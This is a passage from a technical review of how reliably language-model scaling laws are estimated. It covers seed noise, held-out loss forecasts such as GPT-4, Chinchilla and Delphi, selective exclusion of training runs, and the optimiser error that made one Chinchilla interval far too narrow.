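Small differences between two methods are the least reliable. When each method has one run, both runs contribute noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single run. The table shows how large a difference must be to fall outside the range that seed noise alone would produce 95% of the time. The last column converts that difference to compute, assuming a loss of 3 and no loss floor.

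| Standard deviation between seeds | Difference needed | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0027 (Ajroldi and colleagues) | 0.007 | 5% |
| 0.008 (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | 0.022 | 16% |
| 0.02 (Kaplan and colleagues, if a standard deviation) | 0.055 | 44% |

A new method that saves half the compute would pass all of these tests. One that saves 10% would pass only if the noise were at the low end, and a reader can't know whether it is unless the paper reports the noise. Running four seeds per method instead of one halves the difference needed.

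The same reasoning applies to FID scores. Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive, but elsewhere in the paper they raise this threshold to 2% and to 3–4%. The 3–4% threshold is the right one, because with a standard deviation of 1.3% and one run per method, a gap must exceed 3.6% to be significant at the 95% level.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* studies pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on artificial data before it sees real text. It added two seeds for its most important set-up, with 3 billion parameters. In all three runs, the method kept its large gains on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, two tests of predicting how a text continues. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either that it hurt grammar or that it helped. The ordinary model's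 scores on that test varied by 1.6 points. In a test of repeating text word for word, the loss improved in two runs and got worse in the third.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) covers several languages and reports three runs of each set-up. In some cases, one run showed a gain from pre-pretraining and another run of the same set-up showed a loss. One combination, a model with 154 million parameters and an artificial language of nested brackets, improved consistently.

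Benchmark scores are generally noisier than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss, was relatively stable, but accuracy on most benchmarks varied a great deal, even when all eight models saw the data in the same order. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between seeds for some text collections. With a standard deviation of 2 points, two single runs would have to differ by more than 5 points to pass the 95% test. Skipping repeats is therefore harder to justify in a study that predicts benchmark scores than in one that predicts loss.

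Repeating a training run with the same seed is a poor substitute for changing the seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* reports same-seed reruns in four settings where its method was only slightly ahead. The losses moved by at most 0.0029, and the method kept its lead. But with the seed fixed, the only differences came from sources such as the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Dufour and colleagues compared same-seed and different-seed runs for image generators. The standard deviation was 0.047 across 24 runs of one seed, against 0.438 when the seed changed. If language models behave similarly, a result that looks stable in same-seed reruns could still vary about nine times as much across seeds.

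## Single runs, fitted lines and successful predictions

A team that trained every model only once can defend its curve by showing that it correctly predicted the loss of a larger model. In that case, seed noise cannot have distorted the fit much, and error bars might seem to add little. Several well-known predictions were correct, but how much they prove depends on what a scaling law is supposed to be.

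### What the word "law" claims

In its weakest sense, the word means that a formula summarises a set of runs. In the invented five-model example, the line passes within 0.02 of every measured loss. It summarises those five models well, and one run of each is enough to produce it, but the summary does not extend to a sixth model.

A stronger claim is that the same pattern holds in other settings. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code, and again concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The exponents are less stable. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for the best model size at 0.73, and Porian and colleagues moved their estimate from above 0.8 to about 0.5 by changing the training set-up. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, call scaling laws "context-specific"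 and, to some extent, "investigator-specific". A claim that an exponent is the same in two settings needs uncertainty intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and a reader cannot tell from these numbers alone whether they agree.

Developers mostly want a rule that predicts how new models will perform. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* accordingly defines a scaling law as a function that predicts a target model's loss. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, likewise holds that a law is useful only if it can forecast models left out of the fit. Such forecasts, called held-out predictions, are the natural test of a scaling law.

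### Why a correct forecast can be worth more than an interval

An interval calculated from residuals assumes that the formula is correct. If the true curve bends beyond the range of the small runs, adding more small runs narrows the interval around the wrong value. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found in a simulation that standard intervals contained the true value less often than they should when the forecast went beyond the compute range of the fit.

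A held-out run tests the formula and everything else that could make the forecast wrong, such as the rule for setting the learning rate or a fault in the training software. In the invented example, adding a floor of 1 moved the forecast from 1.65 to 1.78. Training the large model could show which forecast was right, which no interval could do. A result of 1.77 would be strong evidence against the line without a floor, however carefully the team had calculated its interval.

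This is a good argument for testing forecasts, but it only supports leaving out intervals if the tests are convincing.

### The forecasts that came true

The longest extrapolation is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI could not afford to tune a model of that size by trial and error, so it developed training methods that behave predictably across scales. It then fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

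where C is training compute and c is the floor, to models that used about 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The forecast was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made it shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reports that the curve predicted the loss "with high accuracy". It shows the result in a plot but gives no figure for the error.

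The DeepMind team tested a forecast of the best model size rather than of a loss. Its three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters. Chinchilla, which went on to beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, has 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues write that, because of the cost, they had "only two comparable training runs" at large scale and no tests at intermediate scales. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text, so some of its lead may have come from these changes. In a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP, a model of the size the team recommended clearly beat one of the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended. That budget was within the range of the fits, so the test supports the team's advice but not extrapolating it to larger budgets.

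Chinchilla's success is also weak evidence for any exact exponent, because loss changes slowly around the best model size. The table uses the values that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the DeepMind data and holds compute at Chinchilla's budget.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Fitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.45 trillion | 1.976 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.973 |
| 100 billion | 0.98 trillion | 1.974 |
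| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.991 |

This formula puts the best size at about 4.9 billion parameters for the largest of the study's nine fixed budgets, a budget about 200 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Extrapolating from there to Chinchilla's budget gives a best size of 40 billion with an exponent of 0.40, 100 billion with 0.57, and about 230 billion with the Kaplan exponent of 0.73. By the same formula, any size from 40 to 100 billion would have beaten 280 billion by at least 0.015. The result is therefore good evidence against 0.73, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.40 and 0.57.

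Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on three text collections. They assumed that the two exponents in the Hoffmann formula are equal and rewrote it as

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)C^−η

where M is the number of training tokens per parameter. They fitted the four unknown values, E, a, b and η, to just five small runs. They then predicted the loss of two much larger ones, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens and a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. These took about 300 and 240 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. Both predictions were within 0.7%.

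This case shows the defence of held-out tests at its strongest. With five runs and four fitted values, the usual 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side, which is probably too wide to be useful. The two large runs were far more informative. However, Gadre and colleagues had first searched over 435 small models and some at the two target sizes, all trained on a different mix of text. They then picked four small configurations that followed the overall trend, and saw that a curve through those four also predicted the larger models. The final tests used other text collections, so they were not circular, but the team already had reason to expect them to succeed.

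Will Held and the Marin community released Delphi, a set of open models, in 2026. According to *About Delphi*, Marin's model card for the largest model, a "pre-registered forecast" came within 0.2% of that model's final loss. The model has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for seven held-out Delphi runs, three each at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and one at 10^23. Marin's forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average. A plain Hoffmann formula fitted to the 81 smaller runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. The large runs exposed a fault in the plain formula that could easily have been absent from an interval calculated from its residuals.

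The team behind the particle-physics study checked its predictions against more models than the other published tests did. It fitted a curve to models trained with up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. The curve's predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. For each combination of model size and compute in the fit, the team had tried several learning rates and seeds but kept only the run with the lowest loss, so it did not use the repeated runs to measure how much the loss varied.

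| Forecast | Large runs compared with it | Reported miss | Public before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | No figure | No |
| Chinchilla | 1, compared with Gopher | No loss forecast | No |
| Gadre and colleagues | 2 | 0.7% for each | No |
| Delphi | 1 in the model card | 0.2% | Pre-registered, according to Marin |
| *Predict before you train* | 5 | 0.66% at most | No |

None of these accounts gives a tolerance, meaning the largest miss that the team would still have counted as a success.

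### What a single success can establish

Checking a forecast against one target gives one observation of how reliable the forecasting method is. If the method has a fixed probability of success and has succeeded in its only trial, the 95% lower confidence limit on that probability is just 5%. Two independent successes raise this limit to 22%, and five raise it to 55%. Showing at the same confidence level that a method works at least 90% of the time would take 29 successes without a failure.

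Even these numbers are too favorable, because they assume the tests are independent. The five particle-physics models all test the same fitted curve. If that curve happens to be good, all five forecasts will look good, even if the team's method doesn't usually produce good fits. Independent tests would each need a new set of small runs, preferably from another team.

A single accurate forecast can also be partly luck, since a curve with the wrong slope can still cross the true curve near the target. The Delphi results are a possible example. The 0.2% error for the largest run is less than 0.008 nats for any loss below 4 nats. If the model card and *Meta Models* refer to the same loss, the forecasts for the other six held-out runs must have been off by about 0.02 on average, more than twice the error for the largest run. Errors normally grow with distance, but here the most distant forecast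 was the most accurate. An average error of 0.02 is also several times the variation between seeds that most studies of language models have found, so it probably comes from the curve.

Whether a forecast error is small depends on the decision the forecast supports. Because the loss has a floor, the same percentage error corresponds to a larger difference in compute as the loss approaches it. An error of 0.7% is equivalent to about 60% more compute at Chinchilla's fitted loss of 1.97, compared with about 10% at a loss of 3. At Chinchilla's budget, the fitted losses for 70 billion parameters (Chinchilla's size) and 280 billion (Gopher's) differ by 0.9%. A forecast with an error of 0.7% would therefore be barely accurate enough to choose between the two sizes, unless the errors for the two models happened to cancel.

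Without a stated tolerance, a team can also count a forecast as a success when the loss turns out lower than predicted. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a later forecast by the Marin team, for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The team registered a loss of 2.252 when it launched the run, and the final loss was lower. A lower loss is better for anyone who wants to use the model, but the forecast was still wrong by some amount. A prediction interval published with the forecast would have shown whether the team expected a miss of that size.

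The main weakness in the argument that a correct forecast makes intervals unnecessary is that a single predicted number can turn out to be "close" without showing how demanding the test was. A prediction interval is a tolerance that a team sets before it sees the result. A forecast passes a demanding test if the result falls inside a narrow interval, but passing means little if the interval is so wide that almost any result would fit.

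Readers also don't know how many forecasts failed. Suppose ten teams each have a 30% chance of coming within 0.7% of the measured loss, and only successful teams publish. There is a 97% chance that at least one team publishes a success, and readers would not see the failed attempts. Of the five forecasts in the table, only Delphi's was on record in advance, which makes a failure harder to hide. Failures do get published as baselines for new methods. *Meta Models*, for example, reports the plain formula's poor result on Delphi for comparison with a more accurate method.

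A successful forecast doesn't give the error of the next one, which is usually for a larger model. Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. If a curve is exactly right at the largest of the small runs but its exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast for the loss above the floor is off by about 6% at 300 times the compute and 11% at 30,000 times. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) also found in *Ambiguous Fits* that curves that fit the same small runs equally well, including Delphi's, can diverge widely at larger scales. A developer who has checked a forecast at 10^23 FLOP and is about to train a model at 10^25 still needs an estimate of how far off the next forecast could be.

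### What a good loss forecast leaves untested

A curve can predict loss perfectly and still give bad advice on how to train a model. The reason is the problem that Kricheli and colleagues identified: if every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, the fit cannot reliably separate A from B in the Hoffmann formula. But the best number of tokens per parameter depends on both. If both exponents equal α, it is

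k = (B/A)^(1/α)

The table shows three invented sets of values with α = 0.35 and the same floor. For a model of any size trained on 20 tokens per parameter, all three give the same loss.

| A | B | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 913 | 3 |
| 480 | 1,370 | 20 |
| 320 | 1,826 | 145 |

A team that trained all its small models at 20 tokens per parameter, then tested its forecast on a large model at the same ratio, would see a perfect match in all three cases and could not tell whether 3, 20 or 145 was best. Gadre and colleagues avoided this by including one small model trained at 320 tokens per parameter in the fit and testing the forecast on a model trained at 640. Their test is therefore stronger than it appears from the 0.7% figure alone, though it still relies on their assumption that the two exponents are equal.

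The team could have spotted this problem from a wide interval on A or B, even though the held-out test went well. Intervals on parameters and tests on large models can detect different faults, so one is not a substitute for the other.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Many people care less about loss than about what a model can do, such as answer questions or solve mathematical problems. Gadre and colleagues forecast this by predicting the loss from compute and tokens per parameter, then using a second curve to convert the loss into an average error rate on 17 tests. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, one of the three text collections, the forecast was within 0.05% of the measured error rate. For the other two collections, the forecasts were off by 0.14% and 2.94%.

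The forecasts were accurate for the average but had large errors on single tests. For the text-continuation test HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the text collection. The forecast for the average also depended heavily on one compute-intensive run. When the team left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out when fitting the second curve, the forecast's error for the RedPajama model rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

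Lourie and colleagues re-examined all 46 tests for which Gadre and colleagues had results. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. Gadre and colleagues had left many of these tests out of their average because small models scored close to chance, so the count does not contradict their result for the 17. But it does show that a law for loss cannot simply be used to predict a particular ability.

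Results on the same test can also follow different trends in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten tests that both teams had used, and showed three where the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies used different model designs, and one offered fewer answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a reading test, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on the C4 web collection when loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

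Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, are more optimistic. They found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. In their experiments, forecasting accuracy directly from compute worked better than using an intermediate step, which can compound errors. Lourie and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods may help.

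Benchmark accuracy is hardest to forecast when small models score near zero, as they do on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest Delphi model, whose loss Marin had forecast to within 0.2%, and found that it solves 25.9% of the problems. A standard curve fitted to the accuracy of models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP underestimated this score by 13 percentage points. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

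Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried the two-step method that Marin uses. The first step predicts how well a model anticipates the text of worked solutions, and the second converts that prediction into accuracy. When they fitted both steps to small Delphi models, the predicted accuracy stayed close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Marin fits the second step to stronger models from other developers, which a company training the most capable model yet cannot do. Even with those models, small errors in the first step became large errors in predicted accuracy, because the largest Delphi model was close to the steepest part of the second step's curve.

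Their own method came within 3 points using models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP. It gives the small models help from a stronger model that has seen the solution, so that they score above zero, and then extrapolates to a model without help. They ran this test after Marin had released the large model, and they could compare the forecast with only that one run at 10^23 FLOP.

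## Which runs are left out of the fit

Selective inclusion means fitting a scaling law to only some of the available runs. The choice of runs can change the fitted curve, and with it the intervals and held-out test results. A team can set a rule before training, such as using only models with at least two layers. It can also look at the plot and remove the runs that lie far from the line, either telling readers or not. The curve and interval can be the same in all three cases, but readers can't judge an exclusion they don't know about.

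### How leaving out a run narrows the interval

Suppose the team in the invented five-model example had also trained a model with 3 million parameters and measured a loss of 3.85. The line through the other five models predicts a loss of 3.65. The table shows the fit with and without this run. The last row leaves out both this run and the 100-million-parameter run, which was the furthest of the original five from the line.

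| Runs in the fit | Exponent (95% interval) | Forecast at 100 billion parameters (95% prediction interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.083 (0.072–0.094) | 1.58 (1.43–1.75) |
| Without the 3-million run | 0.076 (0.072–0.081) | 1.65 (1.59–1.71) |
| Without the 3-million and 100-million runs | 0.076 (0.074–0.079) | 1.65 (1.62–1.69) |

The width of each interval is proportional to the typical residual, which falls from 1.9% of the loss to 0.5% and then to 0.2% as runs are left out. Two other effects widen the interval. The multiplier t rises from 2.78 to 3.18 and then to 4.30 with fewer runs, and dropping the smallest model shortens the range of sizes. Here the smaller residuals outweigh both effects.

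Leaving out the 3-million run changes the forecast, which a reader who saw both fits would notice, whereas leaving out the 100-million run changes almost nothing except the intervals. Four repeats of the 100-million run gave nearly the same loss, so its distance from the line was not chance. Removing it would make the team's result look more precise and hide a sign that something was wrong with the curve or the training.

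When a team leaves runs out of a fit, the usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that the remaining runs are the only ones it trained. If the removed runs were off the line only because of ordinary noise, a "95%" interval will contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

### Exclusions that papers disclose

Some exclusions follow a rule that a team could write down before training. Li and colleagues report that Hoffmann and colleagues used only the last 15% of checkpoints, and that Hilton and colleagues excluded early checkpoints in a 2023 study of reinforcement learning. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their learning curves only to steps after the warm-up.

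Other exclusions are justified by how the results look when plotted. Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of their fit of loss against compute. Their plot has what they call a "conspicuous lump" where the best models change from one layer to two. They mention the exclusion in the caption, but don't say there how many runs it removed or whether they chose the rule before seeing the lump. Another plot in the paper supports the choice, since models with at least two layers follow a single trend unless their shape is extreme.

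The same paper reports a poor fit for the smallest data set, about 20 million tokens. One pass through that text took only 40 training steps, and the team suggests that such a small data set may be "a different regime". The paper does not say that the team dropped these runs.

One scaling-law study used only "stable" runs trained with the Adam optimiser in its learning-curve fit. To save memory, the team had used a different optimiser for models with more than a billion parameters, so this rule left out the largest models. The paper does not define "stable", so readers cannot tell which other runs the rule removed.

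*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to images, video and mathematics. Image and video models with roughly 10,000 parameters did worse than the trend. The suggested reason is that the inputs, 3,072 tokens for a 32 × 32 image and 4,096 for a video clip, may be too long for models with so few parameters. Li and colleagues record that Henighan's team dropped its smallest models.

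Henighan and colleagues also left two types of mathematics problem out of their main plots. On these problems, larger models had worse loss but higher accuracy than some smaller ones. They wrote that the poor loss "would dominate the trends". Although they removed test problems rather than training runs, the effect is similar because the main plots omit a case where loss failed to improve with size.

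The largest documented exclusion is in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which studied what happens when a model trains on the same text several times. In its formula, the value of extra repetitions and extra parameters shrinks towards zero, so the predicted loss can level off but never rise. However, the loss of several models trained on 100 million tokens rose at 200 epochs (passes through the text) and then fell again.

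The team removed most such runs and fitted the formula to the remaining 182. It also did a second fit, using a formula that allows the loss to rise, on 296 runs that included the harmful cases. The main fit therefore used 114 fewer runs than the second, a difference of 39%.

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that a developer can avoid the problem by stopping training earlier or using a smaller model, and that better methods for preventing overfitting would probably remove it. This is reasonable if the formula is only meant to guide well-managed training. But they could not identify every harmful case, because they had trained only one model on some amounts of data and could not tell whether its loss was already rising.

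The formula explains 78% of the variation in loss (R²) among the 182 runs. That figure is weak evidence of how well the formula predicts the runs the researchers removed, and they warn that it greatly underestimates the loss of failing models, such as those trained for 44 epochs. The two formulas implied similar ways to divide compute between parameters and epochs, but gave different estimates of how much repeated data helps. Both the formula and the set of runs changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of excluding runs.

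A team can also discard fitted curves instead of runs, as Ivgi and colleagues did when they kept only the middle 95% of their bootstrap results. This does no harm if the study reports that range as a 95% interval. But a standard error calculated from the trimmed set would be about 13% too small if the refitted values were normally distributed, and much further off if a few refits gave extreme values.

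### Five runs in the Chinchilla data

Besiroglu and colleagues left five of the 245 runs they had recovered from the DeepMind figure out of their main fit. Each of the five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some models in this group had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. The team could not explain why, and found the five hard to fit with the Hoffmann formula. It published the fit both ways, with standard errors in brackets:

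| Fitted value | Without the five (240 runs) | With the five (245 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| B | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |

The five runs had very little data for their size, so they mainly affect the data term, B/D^β. Including them raises β by about four times its standard error in the 240-run fit. It also makes the standard error of β almost three times as large and that of B nearly 50 times as large. The smaller standard errors from the 240 runs are valid only if the other five do not belong in the fit.

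Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that their main findings stay the same with the five runs included, and their criticism of DeepMind's published values holds in both fits. The effect on the best model size is less clear, because the exponent they print for the fit with the five runs, 0.512, doesn't match their table. The exponent is β/(α + β), and the values in the table give 0.567, compared with 0.513 without the five runs. The error is probably in the 0.512, because the other numbers are consistent with the main fit. At 100 billion tokens, for example, the floor and the data penalty add up to 2.02 with the five runs and 2.01 without them.

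If 0.567 is right, including the five runs raises the best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget from about 73 billion to about 120 billion parameters and lowers the best number of tokens per parameter from about 18 to 6. The paper gives 25.6 tokens per parameter. Choosing the wrong size would still make little practical difference, because in the fit with all 245 runs, a model with 70 billion parameters has a loss only about 0.003 above the minimum.

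### Refits on chosen subsets

Li and colleagues tested the effect of including only some runs by refitting the Hoffmann formula to parts of three datasets: their own models (12 million to 1 billion parameters), the models from Porian and colleagues (5 million to 901 million), and the recovered DeepMind data.

For budgets above 10^22 FLOP, fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a predicted optimum below 20, the usual rule of thumb, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave one above it. The limits were chosen to exclude 20. Keeping only models with up to about 100 million parameters also caused "a major shift" in the predicted optimum.

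If the formula were exactly right and the losses had no noise, both subsets would give the same optimum, so noise or a fault in the formula must have affected the answer. A team that only trains models with ratios on one side of the true optimum could recommend a ratio on that side. Li and colleagues therefore recommend covering a wide range of ratios.

Their test does not show how much of the shift comes from the choice of runs and how much from having fewer of them. They judged their fits only by comparing them with published scaling laws. Refitting the curve to random subsets of the same size would have given a baseline.

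They also tested whether including badly tuned runs changes the fit, using models they had trained at several learning rates. In this data set, fitting only the run with the best learning rate for each combination of model size and token count gave almost the same law as fitting all the runs, so there was little need to remove the badly tuned ones. But keeping only the runs with one fixed learning rate could change the law dramatically.

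Including checkpoints from the middle of training moved the fits closer to DeepMind's published law, with or without the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run. The size of this effect depended on the other choices made in the analysis.

### When leaving out a run is justified

Excluding a run can make a forecast more accurate. A forecast for a large model depends on the trend among large models, which a very small model may not follow. The very small model also strongly affects the slope of the fit because it lies at the end of the range. If the 3-million-parameter model in the invented example is too small to learn properly, the forecast of 1.58 from the fit to all six runs is too optimistic.

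A good reason for excluding runs should also predict which similar runs will behave normally. Henighan and colleagues attributed the failure of tiny models to the length of their input, which implies that these models should do better on smaller images. An 8 × 8 image takes only 192 tokens, and at that resolution the smallest models did not fall below the trend. Besiroglu and colleagues had no comparable explanation for the five runs they excluded, which made it more important to show the fit with those runs included.

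A rule set in advance stops a team from choosing runs by their residuals, but the rule can still bias the result. For example, a team could decide before training to use only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and that rule would have shifted the optimum in the refits by Li and colleagues in one direction.

Reporting the fit with and without the excluded runs shows whether the exclusion matters, and it requires no new training. If the results agree, readers can ignore the dispute over which runs belong. If they differ, the difference is a source of uncertainty that the interval from either fit may not reflect. In the invented example, the interval without the smallest model is 1.59 to 1.71, which does not contain the forecast of 1.58 from all six runs. Readers can then decide whether the reason for leaving out the run justifies relying on the narrower interval.

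### Exclusions that nobody reports

Nobody knows how often teams leave runs out of a fit without reporting it, because a plot with the failed runs removed can look exactly like one from a study in which no run failed.

The survey by Li and colleagues gives only indirect evidence. Its appendix has a column for the subsets of data that each paper used. The entry is "not specified" for 22 of the 51 papers, "no" for 16, and a description of the selection for five. The question does not apply to seven papers, and one entry is blank. "Not specified" does not mean that a team removed anything. The column also misses some disclosed exclusions. It has "not specified" for Kaplan and colleagues, despite their caption about one-layer networks, and "no" for Besiroglu and colleagues, despite the five runs missing from their main fit.

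The number of runs a paper reports does not always match the number in its plots. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported training more than 400 models, but Besiroglu and colleagues recovered only 245 from the figure. Li and colleagues write that, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, the figure includes all the models. Overlapping dots or a different way of counting runs could explain the gap, so it is not evidence that DeepMind removed unfavourable results. Without a full list of runs, outsiders cannot check whether the missing ones followed the same curve.

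## What a reported interval covers: the Chinchilla case and recent papers

An interval can be too narrow even when the fit includes every run. The best-documented case is in the Chinchilla study, one of the few scaling-law papers to report intervals for its exponents. A mistake in the curve fitting made one of those intervals about 50 times too narrow.

### The ranges in the Chinchilla paper

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. In the first, they found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and fitted a parabola to locate the best size for each budget. In the third, they fitted the five-value formula to all the final losses. To get an 80% interval for each exponent, they drew 100 samples,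 each containing 80% of the data, repeated the estimate on each sample and took the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results.

| Method | Exponent for the best model size | 10th to 90th percentile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 0.014 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 0.072 |
| Formula fitted to all final losses | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 0.001 |

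The range in the last row excludes the estimate it is meant to describe, and rounding does not explain this. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values of α and β, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file. These values give an exponent of 0.2849/(0.3392 + 0.2849) = 0.4565, which rounds to 0.46 and is still above the range.

The range also lies entirely below the other two, so if all three ranges are accurate, the methods disagree. Hoffmann and colleagues described the three predictions as comparable. They attributed the lower value to curvature in the data and to the Huber loss, which made the fit treat the low-budget runs as outliers.

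The resampling procedure may have narrowed all three ranges. If the team drew each 80% sample without replacement, any two samples shared most of their runs, so the results varied less than those of independent studies would. For an ordinary estimate, the spread between such samples is √(1/0.8 − 1) = 0.5 times the true standard error. This could make an interval half as wide as it should be, but not 50 times too narrow.

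### From 240 runs to 600,000

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 245 runs from a DeepMind figure, excluded five outliers, and refitted the formula to the rest. They got an exponent of 0.513 for the best model size, with a bootstrap standard error of 0.018.

An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to each side, so its width here is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018, or about 0.046. The range in the Chinchilla paper is 0.001 wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 46 times narrower needs 46² times as many runs:

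240 × 46² = 240 × 2,116 ≈ 508,000

Besiroglu and colleagues rounded the width up to 0.05, which makes the ratio 50 and the answer 240 × 2,500 = 600,000. They mix the two calculations in the line "240 × 2116 = 600,000". The difference hardly matters, because both results are far above the 400 to 500 models that DeepMind had probably trained.

The ratio is uncertain because the printed limits have only three decimals. Limits of 0.454 and 0.455 could be up to 0.002 apart before rounding. At that width, the same calculation gives about 130,000 runs, still far more than any team has trained.

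One possible objection was that the error came from the recovered data. The figure shows each loss as one of 256 colours, so Besiroglu and colleagues could read it only to within about 0.01. This imprecision is larger than most measurements of variation between seeds, and extra noise in the losses widens an interval.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested this with a different figure from the same paper, which shows the loss on the vertical axis instead of by colour. Their software reads each dot's coordinates from the drawing instructions in the PDF, so the main source of error is the rounding of the axis labels, which limits the values to three or four significant figures. They recovered 115 runs, refitted the formula and followed DeepMind's resampling procedure. The interval was about 0.045 wide, around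 a central estimate of about 0.50.

Errors in reading the colours are therefore very unlikely to have produced the wide interval. But the close match between 0.045 and 0.046 is partly luck, because the two teams used different numbers of runs and resampled them differently.

Other researchers now use the recovered runs in place of the originals. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a new formula to the 245 points, and Mlodozeniec and Frei use a version with 123 runs from the nine fixed budgets. Any interval computed from these data reflects only some of the more than 400 models that DeepMind trained.

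### An optimiser that stopped too early

After Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind study, explained what had gone wrong. An optimiser fits the formula by starting from a guess at the five values and adjusting them step by step to reduce the mismatch between the curve and the measured losses. It stops when another step would barely reduce the mismatch. The DeepMind team had averaged the mismatch over all the runs instead of adding it up.

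The average and the sum are lowest at the same five values, but with 400 runs, the average is 400 times smaller than the sum, and so is the improvement from each step. If the stopping rule uses a fixed threshold, the optimiser therefore stops much sooner when it minimises the average.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the same formula to other models and reports an average mismatch of only about 10⁻⁵. By default, the version of this optimiser in SciPy, a widely used Python library, stops when a step improves a value that small by less than about 2 × 10⁻⁹. An optimiser minimising the average therefore stops at the first step that improves the fit by less than 0.02%, while one minimising the sum over 400 runs continues until a step improves it by less than about 0.00006%. This difference matters because many combinations of the five values fit almost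 equally well, and an optimiser can need many small steps to reach a better one.

Because the optimiser stopped early, the main fit ended before it reached the best values, which made the exponent too low. The early stop also kept the optimiser close to its starting values in the resamples, so all 100 refits gave nearly the same answer. The printed range therefore gave almost no information about how well the runs determined the exponent.

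Sun and Xiao produced an equally narrow interval by starting the fit to each resample from the best values for the full data set instead of running a new search. They describe this as a common shortcut. It has the same effect as the DeepMind error because the refits stay close to their starting values.

Refitting the same data from different starting points, or with a stricter stopping rule, would have revealed the problem without new training runs, because a working optimiser should reach nearly the same values each time. A team can also test its whole procedure, again without new training runs, by fitting simulated datasets with a known exponent and counting how often the interval contains that exponent.

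### What the correction changed

The table compares DeepMind's fitted values with those from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column shows each difference divided by the standard error from the refit.

| Value | DeepMind | Refit (standard error) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 4.1 |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 0.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.4 |
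| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 1.3 |
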